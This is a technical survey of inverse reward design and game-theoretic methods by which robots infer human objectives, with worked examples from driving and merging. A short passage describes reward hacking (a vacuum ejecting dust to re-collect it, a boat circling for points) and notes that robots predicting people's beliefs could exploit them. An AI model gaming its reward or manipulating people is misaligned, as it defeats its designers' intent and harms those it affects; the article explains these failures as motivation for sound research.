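# Inverse reward design and learning human objectives from interaction in robot planning

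## Who knows what in a human–robot interaction

In robot planning, learning human objectives from interaction means that a robot treats people's behaviour as evidence about what they want. The behaviour may be an action (a driver slows down), a correction (someone pushes a robot arm aside) or a reward function, the numerical score an engineer writes to tell a robot which outcomes are better. Inverse reward design is the part of the field that deals with written reward functions, and it treats them only as evidence of what the engineer wanted, because the two often differ.

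Researchers developed these methods for machines that share space with people, such as cars in traffic, robotic arms that hand objects to a worker, and robots in kitchens. A robot working alone can plan using only a model of physics. Near people, it also has to predict their actions, which depend partly on its own. Several families of methods address this problem, and they are easiest to tell apart by what each assumes the robot and the person know about each other.

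### The interaction as a game

The usual model for a robot working alone is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the robot can take, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward, and a horizon (the number of steps the task lasts). "Markov" means that the past affects what happens next only through the present state. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) uses the term "world model" for everything in this list except the reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and planning means looking for a policy that yields a high total reward.

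In much of this literature, the reward is a weighted sum of features. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) writes it as r(s; θ) = θᵀf(s), where f(s) is a list of measurable features of the state s and θ is a list of weights, one for each feature. For a car, the features might be speed, distance to the next vehicle and position in the lane. Learning a person's objective then only requires estimating the weights, which is a large part of the form's appeal. However, the reward cannot depend on anything the features do not capture.

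Once a person enters the scene, two agents are choosing. The roboticist Anca Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, wrote this down as a two-player dynamic game, "dynamic" because the players act again and again over time. The state x has three parts: the world, the robot and the human. At each step the robot takes an action u_R and the human takes an action u_H. Each has a reward function:

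r_R(x, u_R, u_H; θ_R) for the robot, and r_H(x, u_R, u_H; θ_H) for the human.

Each player's total reward, R_R for the robot and R_H for the human, is the sum of that player's rewards from the start to the horizon T. Both reward functions depend on both players' actions, so neither player can plan well without some idea of the other's plan. The parameters θ_R and θ_H represent what is particular to each player's objective. For a human driver, θ_H might be how much weight she puts on getting home quickly relative to keeping her distance.

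Game theory offers two notions of sensible play here. A best response is the action that maximises a player's reward, taking the other player's plan as fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies that are all best responses to one another, so no player gains by changing only her own. The second notion is much more demanding. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* that a player in such a game cannot predict the others first and then optimise, because changing her own plan may change the prediction, so she has to solve both problems together.

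Equilibrium also depends on common knowledge, which requires more than everyone knowing the same thing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), each student arrives in class knowing that the instructor will be late, but may think no other student knows. Once one of them says it aloud, everyone knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows that, and so on without end.

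Even common knowledge of the rewards and of both players' rationality is not enough to produce an equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the game of Chicken, which can be pictured as two drivers meeting where the road narrows. If both give way, each gets 3. If one goes and the other gives way, the one who goes gets 4 and the other gets 2. If both go, both get 0. A driver who thinks the other will give way with probability α expects α + 2 from giving way and 4α from going, so going is better when α is above two thirds. If both drivers are that optimistic, both will go and get 0, although neither has made an error of reasoning. In a two-player game, common knowledge of the players' beliefs about each other's choices rules this out, a result the encyclopedia credits to Brandenburger and Dekel. A robot car and a stranger at a junction are unlikely to have that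 common knowledge.

### Three gaps in knowledge

A planner that computes an equilibrium from known reward functions assumes that θ_R and θ_H are correct and that each player knows both. This assumption can fail in three ways.

The robot may not know the human's objective θ_H. Jain and colleagues describe a robot car at an intersection that has a fraction of a second to work out whether an oncoming driver will go straight or turn left. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, assuming the behaviour is roughly optimal for that function. In its original form, a passive observer studies recorded demonstrations by someone acting alone. Inverse games extend IRL to several players by looking for objectives that would make the observed behaviour an equilibrium. Most inverse-game methods return a single best-fitting estimate, which Jain and colleagues argue makes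 the robot overconfident. When the oncoming car has only just entered the intersection, the best fit may well be "straight", but an experienced human driver would stay wary of a sudden left turn.

The robot may also not know its own correct objective, because the θ_R somebody programmed may be wrong. Dragan's examples are King Midas and the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who both got what they asked for. Inverse reward design treats the written reward function as a proxy and infers the true reward from it and the environment the designer had in mind when she wrote it. Assistance games also address this problem by having the human and the robot share one reward function whose parameters only the human can see.

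When a robot's only job is to help one person, these two gaps become one. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017), which formulates the game much as Dragan does, models a robot assistant by setting the robot's reward equal to the human's, so whatever the robot learns about the person's preferences is also information about its own objective. In traffic the gaps remain separate. A robot car should pursue its passenger's objective, but it also needs to predict the objective of the driver in the next lane, which it has no duty to adopt.

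Finally, the human may not know θ_R. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019) studies the case where the robot knows both objectives, but the person knows only her own and revises her beliefs about the robot's objective as she watches it act. Methods that model the person's beliefs about the robot belong in this category. They carry a risk, since a robot that can predict a person's beliefs can use the prediction to exploit her as well as to inform her.

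Models that admit one of these gaps still assume some common knowledge. In the 2019 paper, the person does not know θ_R, but she does know the probability distribution it came from. Assistance games make a similar assumption with the roles reversed. In the version in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the robot does not know the goal, but both players know the prior probability of each possible goal. The economist John Harsanyi introduced this device in the 1960s to make games with private information solvable. It replaces the assumption that both players know the objectives with the weaker assumption that both know how probable each objective is, though it is hardly obvious that a pedestrian and a delivery robot share a prior.

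### Why not assume that people solve the game

Dragan gives three reasons against having the robot predict a person by solving the whole game as if she were a perfectly rational player. The computation is intractable, the game has many equilibria when the robot's and the person's rewards differ, and people do not make everyday decisions this way.

Computation has become somewhat less of an obstacle since 2017. Jain and colleagues report that modern numerical methods solve trajectory games fast enough for real-time use. Most of these solvers look for an open-loop equilibrium, in which each player commits to an entire sequence of actions at the start, and the solvers need every player's objective as an input. The problem is still hard when objectives are uncertain. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe exact solutions of assistance games as intractable in general, because the robot has to plan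 over everything it might come to believe as well as everything that might happen.

Having many equilibria is a different problem, and faster computers do not help with it. In Chicken, "I go, you wait" and "you go, I wait" are both equilibria, and a robot that has computed both still does not know which one the other driver has in mind. Dragan ties the difficulty to players with different rewards. Nikolaidis and colleagues think it arises in most real problems even when the rewards are identical, and a puzzle from the economist Thomas Schelling supports their view. A couple lose each other in a four-floor department store. They want exactly the same thing, and meeting on any floor is an equilibrium.

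The third reason is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it is much better now than when Dragan wrote. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, recruited 4,900 people and collected 93,460 decisions in 2,416 different two-player games, each with two choices per player and money at stake. They scored each theory's "completeness" on a scale where random guessing gets 0% and a neural network trained on the same decisions gets 100%. Nash equilibrium scored 22%. A model of a player who reasons one step ahead, dislikes risk and makes noisy choices scored 82%. Participants got no feedback between games and changed partners every time, so the result is better evidence about first encounters, such as those between strangers in traffic, than about a worker who spends months beside the same robot.

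In *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023) used a task closer to crossing a road than choosing a row in a payoff table. They linked a driving simulator to a walk-in pedestrian simulator and had 32 driver–pedestrian pairs decide, 40 times each, who would go first. They told both participants to imagine being late for an important meeting while still wanting to stay safe. A behavioural model, in which each party gradually builds up a preference while guessing at the other's, had a prediction error 70% lower than a standard Nash model at zebra crossings and 67% lower at unmarked ones. These figures slightly overstate the benefit of the behavioural approach, because that model also used improved payoffs. A fairer comparison uses the improved payoffs throughout and changes only the solution method, which was still enough to separate the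 worst of the five models from the best at unmarked crossings. The second-best model was a simple regression on the car's arrival time and the pedestrian's waiting time, with no strategic reasoning.

Dragan responded by replacing the model of a human who solves the game with simpler ones. In some of her group's work, the person is a collaborator who shares the robot's reward and either plans perfectly or picks whichever action looks best at the moment. In the driving work, the person computes a best response to the car's plan without trying to influence it.

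### From an action to an objective

A person who always picks the best action is convenient for prediction and treacherous for inference. If the robot assumes that such a person never errs, one slip on her part gives her true objective a probability of zero, and no later evidence can revive it. The standard remedy is noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(u_H | x, u_R, θ_H) ∝ exp(β · R_H(x, u_R, u_H; θ_H)).

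The probability that the person takes an action grows exponentially with its value to her. β sets how reliably she picks the better option. She chooses at random when β = 0, and her probability of choosing the best action approaches 1 as β goes to infinity. Dragan's version leaves β out, which is the same as setting it to 1.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the exponential form of the person's choice distribution by supposing the robot knows only that her expected reward falls short of the maximum by some fixed amount. Many probability distributions over her choices satisfy this condition. The exponential is the one with the greatest entropy, meaning it builds in the fewest further assumptions, and each size of shortfall corresponds to exactly one β.

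That is a good argument for using the formula as a default, but a much weaker one for believing that it describes how people choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that marketing researchers have long used a rival, the random-utility model, in which people maximise a value that fluctuates at random. The paper also makes the deeper objection that people act for reasons, and no single utility function captures all of them. Zhu and colleagues' noisy-choice rule is the same formula when there are two options, and it accounts for much of the success of their simpler model. But when they let the noise vary from game to game, with the depth of reasoning fixed at two steps, completeness rose to 96%. People were noisier in games that were harder to think through, so a single β per person is probably too crude.

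With a model of how objectives produce actions, the robot can run the inference backwards. It starts with a belief b(θ_H), a probability for each candidate objective, and after seeing an action it applies Bayes' rule:

b′(θ_H) ∝ b(θ_H) · P(u_H | x, u_R, θ_H).

The robot shifts probability toward objectives that made the person's action likely. This update is Bayesian IRL when applied to a complete recorded trajectory. During a live interaction, the robot has seen only the beginning of the trajectory, so Dragan's group had it average over the ways the person might continue.

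Suppose a robot car meets a driver who is either "yielding" or "aggressive", and it gives each type a probability of 0.5. For the yielding type, braking is worth 1 more than going, and for the aggressive type it is worth 1 less. With β = 1, the formula gives the yielding type a probability of e/(e + 1), or 0.73, of braking, and the aggressive type a probability of 0.27. If the driver brakes, multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.365 and 0.135. Rescaling these to add up to 1 raises the robot's belief in "yielding" to 0.73. If she brakes again, it rises to 0.88. Each time she brakes, the odds on "yielding" are multiplied by e, about 2.7, and each time she goes, they are divided by e, so braking once and going once returns the robot's belief to 0.5.

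The choice of β strongly affects what the robot infers. If the robot had assumed β = 3, seeing the driver brake once would have raised its belief that the driver was yielding to 0.95. But if drivers behave as β = 1 predicts, an aggressive driver brakes 27% of the time, and each time the robot would become almost certain that it had met a yielding driver. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds more generally that overestimating β is particularly harmful to reward inference, and that estimating β from data helps to avoid this harm.

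What the robot can learn also depends on the situation. Suppose a stalled lorry blocks the road, so that braking is worth 5 more than going to both types. Both now brake more than 99% of the time, and the robot learns nothing from seeing it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove more generally that when an action is equally likely under two goals, the robot's belief does not change, however rational it assumes the person to be. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) therefore has the robot steer the interaction towards states where different goals require different next moves.

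The formula also assumes that the human driver knows what the robot car is about to do, because the probability of her action depends on the robot's plan, u_R. A real driver has to guess that plan. If she brakes because the robot car looks reckless to her, the update still counts her braking as a sign of a yielding temperament, and the robot becomes more likely to pull out in front of her next time.

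## Planning with an equilibrium, with known and with estimated objectives

To interpret a driver's braking correctly, a robot car has to know what she expected the car to do. Equilibrium planners assume that she has solved the same game as the robot and found the same solution, and therefore knows the robot's plan. This is a strong assumption even for a single merge.

### Two cars and one gap

A robot car on a slip road and a human driver on the motorway are heading for the same gap, and each can go or yield. The table lists the robot's reward first and the human's second.

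| | Human goes | Human yields |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| Robot yields | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

As in Chicken, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. Unlike in Chicken, both do worse if both yield than if only one had gone, because no one uses the gap. "Robot goes, human yields" is an equilibrium because either player would lose by switching alone: the robot's payoff would fall from 2 to 0, and the human's from 1 to −10. "Human goes, robot yields" is an equilibrium for the same reason.

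The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. If the human goes with probability p, going is worth −10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 12p to the robot, and yielding is worth p. The robot is indifferent when these are equal, at p = 2/13, or about 15%. The game is symmetric, so the robot also has to go with probability 2/13 to keep the human indifferent. Both then yield in 72% of merges, exactly one car goes in 26%, and they crash in 2.4%. This equilibrium is a poor basis for designing a car, because of the crashes and because each player's expected reward is only 2/13, much less than the 1 that a player gets for yielding in either pure equilibrium.

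So the robot should play one of the pure equilibria, but the game does not determine which. If the robot and the human each choose the equilibrium they prefer, both go and they crash, even though each has played their part of a Nash equilibrium. If each defers to the other's preference, both cars stop.

### Computing an equilibrium for moving vehicles

Real drivers steer and accelerate continuously for several seconds, which no two-by-two table can capture, and finding a global Nash equilibrium of such a game is generally intractable. Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, borrowed a trick from single-robot control, which is to replace the hard problem with a series of easy ones. The easy problems are linear-quadratic games, where the motion is linear in the state and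 the controls, and the costs are quadratic. (This literature has players minimise costs, which are just negative rewards.)

A toy example shows why these games are easy to solve. Two cars are 6 metres short of a comfortable gap. Car 1 can widen it by u₁ and car 2 by u₂. Each car minimizes the square of the remaining shortfall plus the square of its own effort, which for car 1 is (6 − u₁ − u₂)² + u₁². Setting the derivative with respect to u₁ to zero gives u₁ = 6 − u₁ − u₂, and car 2 has the matching equation. Neither car can solve its equation alone because each contains the other car's action, but both equations are linear, and solving them together gives 2 metres each. A car that expected the other to do nothing would widen the gap by 3 metres.

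When the game has many time steps, the solver starts from the last one. There it solves a small set of linear equations like these, which gives every player's action as a linear function of the state and every player's remaining cost as a quadratic one. It then moves one step back and does the same again. The equations that carry the costs backwards are known as coupled Riccati equations. The full method for a nonlinear game goes as follows:

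1. Roll out. Start from a guess at every player's strategy and simulate the true, nonlinear motion. This gives a trajectory of states x̂(t) and controls û_i(t).
2. Linearise the dynamics. Work out how small deviations from this trajectory, δx and δu_i, would develop: δẋ ≈ A(t)δx + Σ B_i(t)δu_i.
3. Make the costs quadratic, using the first and second derivatives of each player's cost along the trajectory.
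4. Solve the resulting linear-quadratic game with the coupled Riccati equations. Each player gets a rule u_i = û_i − P_i δx − α_i, where P_i says how to react if the state strays from the trajectory and α_i corrects the planned control itself.
5. Apply only a small fraction η of the correction α_i, for instance η = 0.01. A full step often moves the trajectory so far that the approximations no longer hold, and the method diverges.
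6. Repeat from the first step until the trajectory stops changing. At that point every α_i is zero.

The P_i term makes the result a feedback strategy, which specifies what to do when somebody deviates, unlike the open-loop plans that most other solvers produce.

For a simulated intersection with two cars and a pedestrian, each round took under 8 milliseconds on a 2017 laptop, and the whole solution took under a quarter of a second. In a hardware collision-avoidance test, replanning took under 50 milliseconds. The method scales less well to crowds because the computation in the Riccati step grows with the cube of the number of players times the cube of the number of state variables. Doubling the number of cars also doubles the number of state variables, so it multiplies this computation by 64.

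A single-robot planner can check that each round lowers the cost. A game has no equivalent check, because a change that lowers one player's cost may raise another's, and Fridovich-Keil and colleagues could not guarantee that the method converges from every starting guess. In their experience, it usually does if the steps are small. The end point is an exact equilibrium of the approximate game around the final trajectory, but it is not always a local Nash equilibrium of the original game. The approximation omits some higher-order effects of one player's controls on another's costs, so a player in the original game may still be able to lower its cost with a small change.

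The solution also depends on the initial guess. In the merge, an initial guess that puts the robot ahead tends to lead to a solution with the robot ahead, so whoever writes the guess is also choosing the equilibrium, perhaps without noticing. The same problem is easier to see in iterated best response, an older method in which the players take turns optimising against each other's current plan. If both cars start out planning to go, the car that updates first yields and the other has no reason to change, so the order of updating determines who gets the gap.

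### Choosing among equilibria

*Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025) makes the choice of equilibrium explicit by looking for the one that minimises a global cost supplied by the user, such as J = αJ¹ + (1 − α)J² for two robots. An outer search builds joint trajectories from short drivable motions, trying the most promising first. For each candidate, an inner search checks whether any robot could have reached the same end state in the same number of steps at a lower cost while the others kept to their plans. If one could, the planner discards that candidate and all its extensions. This pruning discards no equilibria, because a robot that can improve the first part of a trajectory can improve the whole. The inner search ignores deviations that end in a different state, so its test is more lenient than the usual definition of an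 equilibrium.

In a simulated four-way intersection, α alone, with no initial guess, determined which robot crossed first. The first robot did when α was at least 0.5, and the second did when it was lower. Problems with two robots generally took less than five seconds to solve, but one racetrack problem with three robots took almost nine minutes.

The most informative experiment is in the appendix, where Engle and colleagues had robots follow trajectories from different equilibria. The robots collided in most of the cases tested. Almost all scenarios still ended in a collision when the robots could observe each other and each solved the game again at every step, always picking the equilibrium best for itself. This is the same crash as in the merging game, but with realistic vehicle motion, and it suggests that frequent replanning does not remove the need to agree on who goes first. The experiment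 does not establish how often people and robots would disagree, since every agent was a robot pursuing its preferred equilibrium. Engle and colleagues suggest that such mismatches may also explain some human crashes, citing reports that attribute at least 13% of US accidents to a driver's failure to judge another's path or speed. That inference seems weak, because a driver can misjudge speed without being confused about who goes first.

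An outside mediator can also coordinate the drivers. Suppose the mediator tosses a fair coin and tells one driver to go and the other to yield. If both obey, they never crash, and each expects a reward of 1.5, almost ten times what the mixed equilibrium gives. Neither gains by disobeying if the other obeys, so this is a correlated equilibrium. A traffic light works in roughly this way. Engle and colleagues mention correlated equilibrium as a possible extension, along with an outside arbitrator who would set J to settle right of way. An unmarked merge between strangers has no mediator, and the J a robot chooses is of little use if the human doesn't know it.

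### Letting the robot lead

Another way to get a single answer is to give up the symmetry between the players. In Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, the human simply computes a best response to the robot's plan:

u_H*(u_R) = argmax over u_H of R_H(x⁰, u_R, u_H).

The robot knows that she will do this, so it picks the plan that works out best for itself once she has responded:

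u_R* = argmax over u_R of R_R(x⁰, u_R, u_H*(u_R)).

Here x⁰ is the starting state, and R_H was learned beforehand through inverse reinforcement learning. The robot carries out the first action of its plan, observes what happens and plans again. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, an overview of this line of work, describes the model as a two-player leader–follower game, known in economics as a Stackelberg game.

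In the merging game, the human's best response is to yield if the robot commits to going and to go if it commits to yielding. The robot would get 2 from going and 1 from yielding, so it goes. The ambiguity is gone only because the model selects the equilibrium the robot prefers.

Leading can benefit a player even when there is only one equilibrium. In the example of the 6-metre shortfall, the follower makes up half of whatever the leader leaves. A leader who knows this moves only 1.2 metres, and the follower moves 2.4. The leader's cost falls from 8 to 7.2, while the follower's rises from 8 to 11.5. This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, because a leader who took the follower's 2.4 metres as given would rather move 1.8. Engle and colleagues object to leader–follower models because they give one player an unfair advantage, which in driving can make one car too aggressive and the rest too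 timid.

In work by Sadigh and colleagues, optimisation produced driving behaviours that nobody had programmed as signals. The car merged in front of a human driver, anticipating that she would brake, whereas a planner that treated her as a moving obstacle merged behind her. The car also blocked two lanes to get a driver to move into a third. At an intersection, it backed up slightly, which got the human to go first.

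A driving-simulator study tested whether people would respond as the model predicted. According to Dragan, one of the planner's designers, they did so well enough that the robot earned significantly more reward than with the obstacle-avoiding planner. This is good evidence that the robot could influence people as planned, but weaker evidence about safety or the drivers' own interests, because the study compared the robot's reward. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, a later journal article on the same research, concedes that treating other drivers as moving obstacles is physically safe, but criticises it for producing defensive and opaque driving. The gains are mainly in efficiency and communication, and they depend on the human accepting the role of follower. If she thinks she is the leader, both cars go, and the robot has to rely on replanning or a separate safety layer to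 back out in time.

The human in Sadigh and colleagues' model cares only about her own reward, but real drivers sometimes let other cars in. Social value orientation, a measure from social psychology, uses a single angle φ to describe how a person weighs her own reward against someone else's. Her utility is cos φ times her own reward plus sin φ times the other person's. An angle of 0° means pure selfishness, 45° equal weight and 90° pure altruism. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues applied the idea to robot cars in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2019), where the car estimates other drivers' angles from how they drive and uses them to predict what they will do.

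In the merging game, both pure equilibria remain equilibria at every angle from 0° to 90°, but a driver prefers to go first below 45° and to let the other car go first above it. A selfish robot and an altruistic driver therefore agree that the robot should go first. Two altruists disagree about who should go first, as two egoists do, but their mistake is to wait for each other rather than to crash.

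### Working backwards from behaviour to objectives

Except for the car that estimates other drivers' angles, the planners so far need the human's cost function in advance. An inverse game estimates it from her behaviour, by finding the cost function that would make her observed actions part of an equilibrium. In the toy example, suppose the two cars dislike effort to different degrees, so that car 1's cost is (6 − u₁ − u₂)² + r₁u₁² and car 2's is (6 − u₁ − u₂)² + r₂u₂², with both weights unknown. At an equilibrium, r₁u₁ and r₂u₂ both equal the remaining shortfall, 6 − u₁ − u₂. If an observer sees car 1 widen the gap by 1 metre and car 2 by 3 metres, the shortfall is 2, so r₁ must be 2 and r₂ must be 2/3, and the observer now knows both cars' objectives.

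Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2023), in *Online and offline learning of player objectives from partial observations in dynamic games*, do this for whole trajectories seen through noisy sensors. They write the problem as

maximise p(y | x, u) over θ, x, u and λ, subject to G(x, u, λ; θ) = 0.

Here y is the sensor data, x and u are the true states and controls, and θ contains all the players' cost weights. G contains the first-order conditions for an equilibrium, which require that no player can lower their own cost by a small change to their controls and that the motion obeys the laws of physics. The multipliers λ enforce the second requirement. The method searches for the weights, and an equilibrium trajectory for those weights, that best explain the data.

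Some restrictions on θ are necessary. If all the weights were zero, every trajectory would be an equilibrium, so zero weights would fit any observed behaviour. Multiplying all of one player's weights by the same positive factor leaves her behaviour unchanged, so the method can recover only the proportions between her weights.

An observer who sees every state and control perfectly can take the other cars' trajectories as given and solve, in effect, a separate single-agent inverse reinforcement learning problem for each driver. Modeling the game becomes useful when the data are noisy or incomplete, because any guess about one car's unseen movements then has to fit the other drivers' incentives.

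Peters and colleagues compared their joint method with one that first smooths the data and then fits each player's objective separately. They simulated 880 noisy recordings of two vehicles avoiding each other, at 22 levels of noise. The separate method produced weights for which the game had no computable solution in 104 cases, and in 218 cases when the sensors did not record speed, while the joint method never produced such weights. The joint method also predicted future motion better from 5 time steps of data than the separate method did from 15. In one example, a vehicle turned left early to avoid a later encounter. The joint method included future time steps in its estimate, so a modest penalty on getting close was enough to explain the turn. The separate method used only the observed time steps, so it could explain the turn only with an enormous penalty, and it predicted that the vehicles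 would rush away from each other.

All 880 recordings came from simulated players who were in equilibrium and whose costs had exactly the form the method was fitting. The experiment therefore tests how well the method handles noise, but not how it performs when drivers are not playing an equilibrium.

### Planning for more than one possible objective

Jain and colleagues avoid the overconfidence of a single best fit by computing a posterior, the belief about objectives after updating a prior on the observations. Computing it exactly is intractable, so they train a neural network to approximate it. An encoder turns observations into a distribution over a hidden code, a decoder turns the code into game parameters θ, and a game solver turns θ into an equilibrium trajectory. Training adjusts the network until these trajectories match recorded interactions. The recordings don't need labels for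 the drivers' true intentions, because the network can reproduce the trajectories only by passing sensible objectives to the solver.

Training through a game solver requires knowing how an equilibrium shifts when θ changes slightly. The conditions G must continue to hold, so the trajectory and the multipliers have to change along with θ. This gives a system of linear equations that takes little computation to solve once the equilibrium is known. Training took about 14 hours on a desktop computer with 32 processor cores. In operation, the robot no longer needs the solver for inference and can draw 1,000 possible objectives in about 7 milliseconds.

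The main test was 1,500 simulated trials at an intersection, where an oncoming driver was equally likely to turn left across the robot's path or go straight. The table gives collision rates when she turned left. A "collision" here means the cars came closer than they ever did when the robot knew her goal.

| How the robot estimated her goal and planned | She arrived first | Robot arrived first |
|---|---|---|
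| Posterior, planning for the whole distribution | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| Posterior, planning for the most probable goal | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| Best fit, search started at random | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Best fit, search started from the learned prior | 16.28% | 6.03% |
| Random draw from the learned prior, behaviour ignored | 17.83% | 7.59% |

When it mattered most, a robot that watched the driver and computed a best fit was hardly safer than one that ignored her behaviour altogether (last row). Before she reached the intersection, almost any goal explained her movements equally well, so the best fit was close to arbitrary. Most of the improvement came from using the prior properly, since much of it remained when the robot used the posterior but planned only for its most probable goal. Planning for the whole distribution helped further when the robot arrived first, because robots that committed to the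 most probable goal sometimes entered the intersection together with the other car and both had to brake. The more cautious plans were slightly less efficient when she went straight.

A second set of simulations added camera images. In one version, blue cars always turned left and red cars always went straight, so color stood in for turn signals. When the other car arrived first, collisions fell from 1.57% without images to none with them. In another version, trucks could not turn left, and collisions with left-turning cars fell from 1.73% to 0.58%. Each method had 500 runs split across several situations, so each difference is probably only two or three collisions. The network also learned correlations that the experimenters had built into the simulations, and few correlations in real traffic are as reliable.

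The planner in the table's first row uses a contingency game, which Peters (2026) develops at length in *Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Multi-Agent Interaction*. The robot computes one plan that starts with a shared set of actions and then branches into a different continuation for each objective the other driver might have. The plan branches when the robot expects to know which objective is correct.

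The merging game shows why this helps. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 30% chance that the human will go. Its expected reward is 2 − 12 × 0.3 = −1.6 if it goes now and 0.3 if it yields now. It can also wait briefly until her intention is clear, which lowers its reward by 0.5. It then gets 1.5 if she yields and 0.5 if she goes, or 1.2 on average. A robot that commits to its best guess would go now, since she will probably yield, while one that accounts for its uncertainty but never expects to learn more would yield now. In simulated driving with up to three players, Peters found that contingency games were as safe as planning as if the uncertainty would never be resolved, and more efficient. Both were safer than ignoring uncertainty.

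### Inverse games in real time

Inference has to keep up with the other agents' movements to be useful. *Aerial GRIPPER* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a drone that catches a moving target as it tries to escape and reach its own goal. The planner has to estimate how the target trades off saving energy, keeping to its path and escaping. It alternates between two levels. The lower level computes an equilibrium for the current guess at the target's cost weights, and the upper level adjusts the weights to shrink the difference between the target's predicted and actual movements. The computationally demanding step is again working out how the equilibrium depends on the weights. The planner approximates this iteratively instead of inverting a large matrix, which lets it update more than 50 times a second. In a physical experiment, the drone caught the target and delivered it.

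This shows that a point-estimate inverse game can run fast enough for a real, highly dynamic task. It is weaker evidence about interaction with people, because the target was not a person and people are not usually trying to escape. Peters's dissertation is more relevant here because its adaptive planner, which also re-estimates objectives as it runs, ran on a ground robot that interacted with another robot and with a human player. These runs demonstrated real-time operation, but the dissertation measured safety and efficiency in simulation.

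### What the human still has to know

An inverse game drops the assumption that the robot knows the human's objective θ_H, but it usually still assumes that the human knows the robot's objective θ_R and that both play the same equilibrium.

Peters states that the methods in his dissertation assume the robot is unsure about the other agents, while they have perfect knowledge. In the intersection trials of Jain and colleagues, the simulated driver also had this advantage. She chose her actions by solving the game with both cars' true goals, so she always knew where the robot was heading. A collision rate of zero against her doesn't guarantee the same result against a driver who has to guess the robot's goal.

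The assumption of a shared equilibrium affects inference as well as planning. Jain and colleagues' solver returns one equilibrium for each set of objectives, and the network learns to fit observed behaviour using that equilibrium. The conditions used by Peters and colleagues are more flexible because any local equilibrium satisfies them, so the data can favour one over another, but they still require all players to follow the same equilibrium. Suppose that in the merging game the robot's solver always returns "human goes, robot yields", and one day the human yields. With the payoffs in the table, the solver's equilibrium doesn't match her behaviour, so the robot changes her payoffs until it does and concludes that she cares little about who goes first. In fact she cares as much as anyone, but she yielded because she expected the robot to go. At the next merge she may expect the robot to yield,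 but the robot goes because it is now sure that she will yield.

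## Inverse reward design: treating a written reward as evidence

An equilibrium planner can misjudge another driver's objective, but it takes the robot's own objective as its programmers wrote it. If that objective is wrong, better predictions of other people only help the robot pursue it more effectively.

*Inverse Reward Design*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell with Dragan and three other colleagues at Berkeley, starts with the example of an engineer, Alice, programming a robot to drive to a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she rewards the robot for arriving quickly and for staying off the grass where possible. Then the robot comes across lava, which Alice never considered. The value her reward function gives lava is therefore accidental, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive into it.

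Harm caused by something the designer left out of the reward is called a negative side effect. A related failure is reward hacking, where the robot scores well without doing what the designer wanted. A vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dust might eject the dust to collect it again. In one boat-racing game, a boat rewarded for points went round in circles collecting them and never finished the race.

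Alice can't foresee and penalise every such outcome, but the robot can take into account the maps she was looking at when she wrote the reward function. On maps without lava, a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same driving, so her writing one is no evidence that she didn't mean the other.

### The problem and its inverse

A reward design problem has four parts, ⟨r*, M̃, R̃, π(· | r̃, M̃)⟩. The true reward r* is what the designer wants. The training environment M̃ is the world she is writing the reward for. R̃ is the set of proxy rewards she could write. The agent model π gives the probability of each trajectory when the robot receives a proxy r̃ in that environment. Her task is to pick the proxy that leads the robot to earn the most true reward in M̃.

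Satinder Singh and colleagues introduced this problem in 2010 to study robots with limited abilities, which can do better with a proxy than with the true objective. For instance, a robot that plans only a few steps ahead may need a bonus at each waypoint to find its way. Hadfield-Menell's group instead focused on the limitations of the designer, who may choose a bad proxy.

Inverse reward design (IRD) is the reverse problem of inferring the true reward from the proxy. It is defined by the tuple ⟨R, M̃, R̃, π, r̃⟩, where the observed proxy r̃ is now given and a set R of candidate rewards replaces the unknown true reward. The solution is a posterior probability for each candidate. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that R and R̃ need not be the same set. For example, Alice may write her reward in terms of three terrain labels, while the robot considers rewards defined on its raw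 sensor readings.

Hadfield-Menell (2021) argues in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that asking Alice for a reward function can be more useful than asking her to demonstrate the task, even if the robot does not take the reward literally, because people are often bad at demonstrating. Nobody can steer a seven-jointed robot arm by commanding its motors directly, and a clumsy demonstration may not be optimal for any objective in the robot's set. If Alice writes a reward instead, an optimiser works out the movements, which at least score well on that reward.

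### From a proxy to a likelihood

The central assumption is that the higher the true reward of the behaviour a proxy leads to in the training environment, the more likely the designer is to write that proxy. For linear rewards with proxy weights w̃ and true weights w*, this assumption becomes a formula in four steps.

1. The designer expects the robot to be roughly optimal for whatever she writes, so that π(ξ | w̃, M̃) ∝ exp(w̃ᵀφ(ξ)). Here ξ is a trajectory and φ(ξ) adds up its features, such as the number of grass cells it crosses.
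2. Averaging over these trajectories gives the feature totals she should expect from the proxy, φ̃ = E[φ(ξ)].
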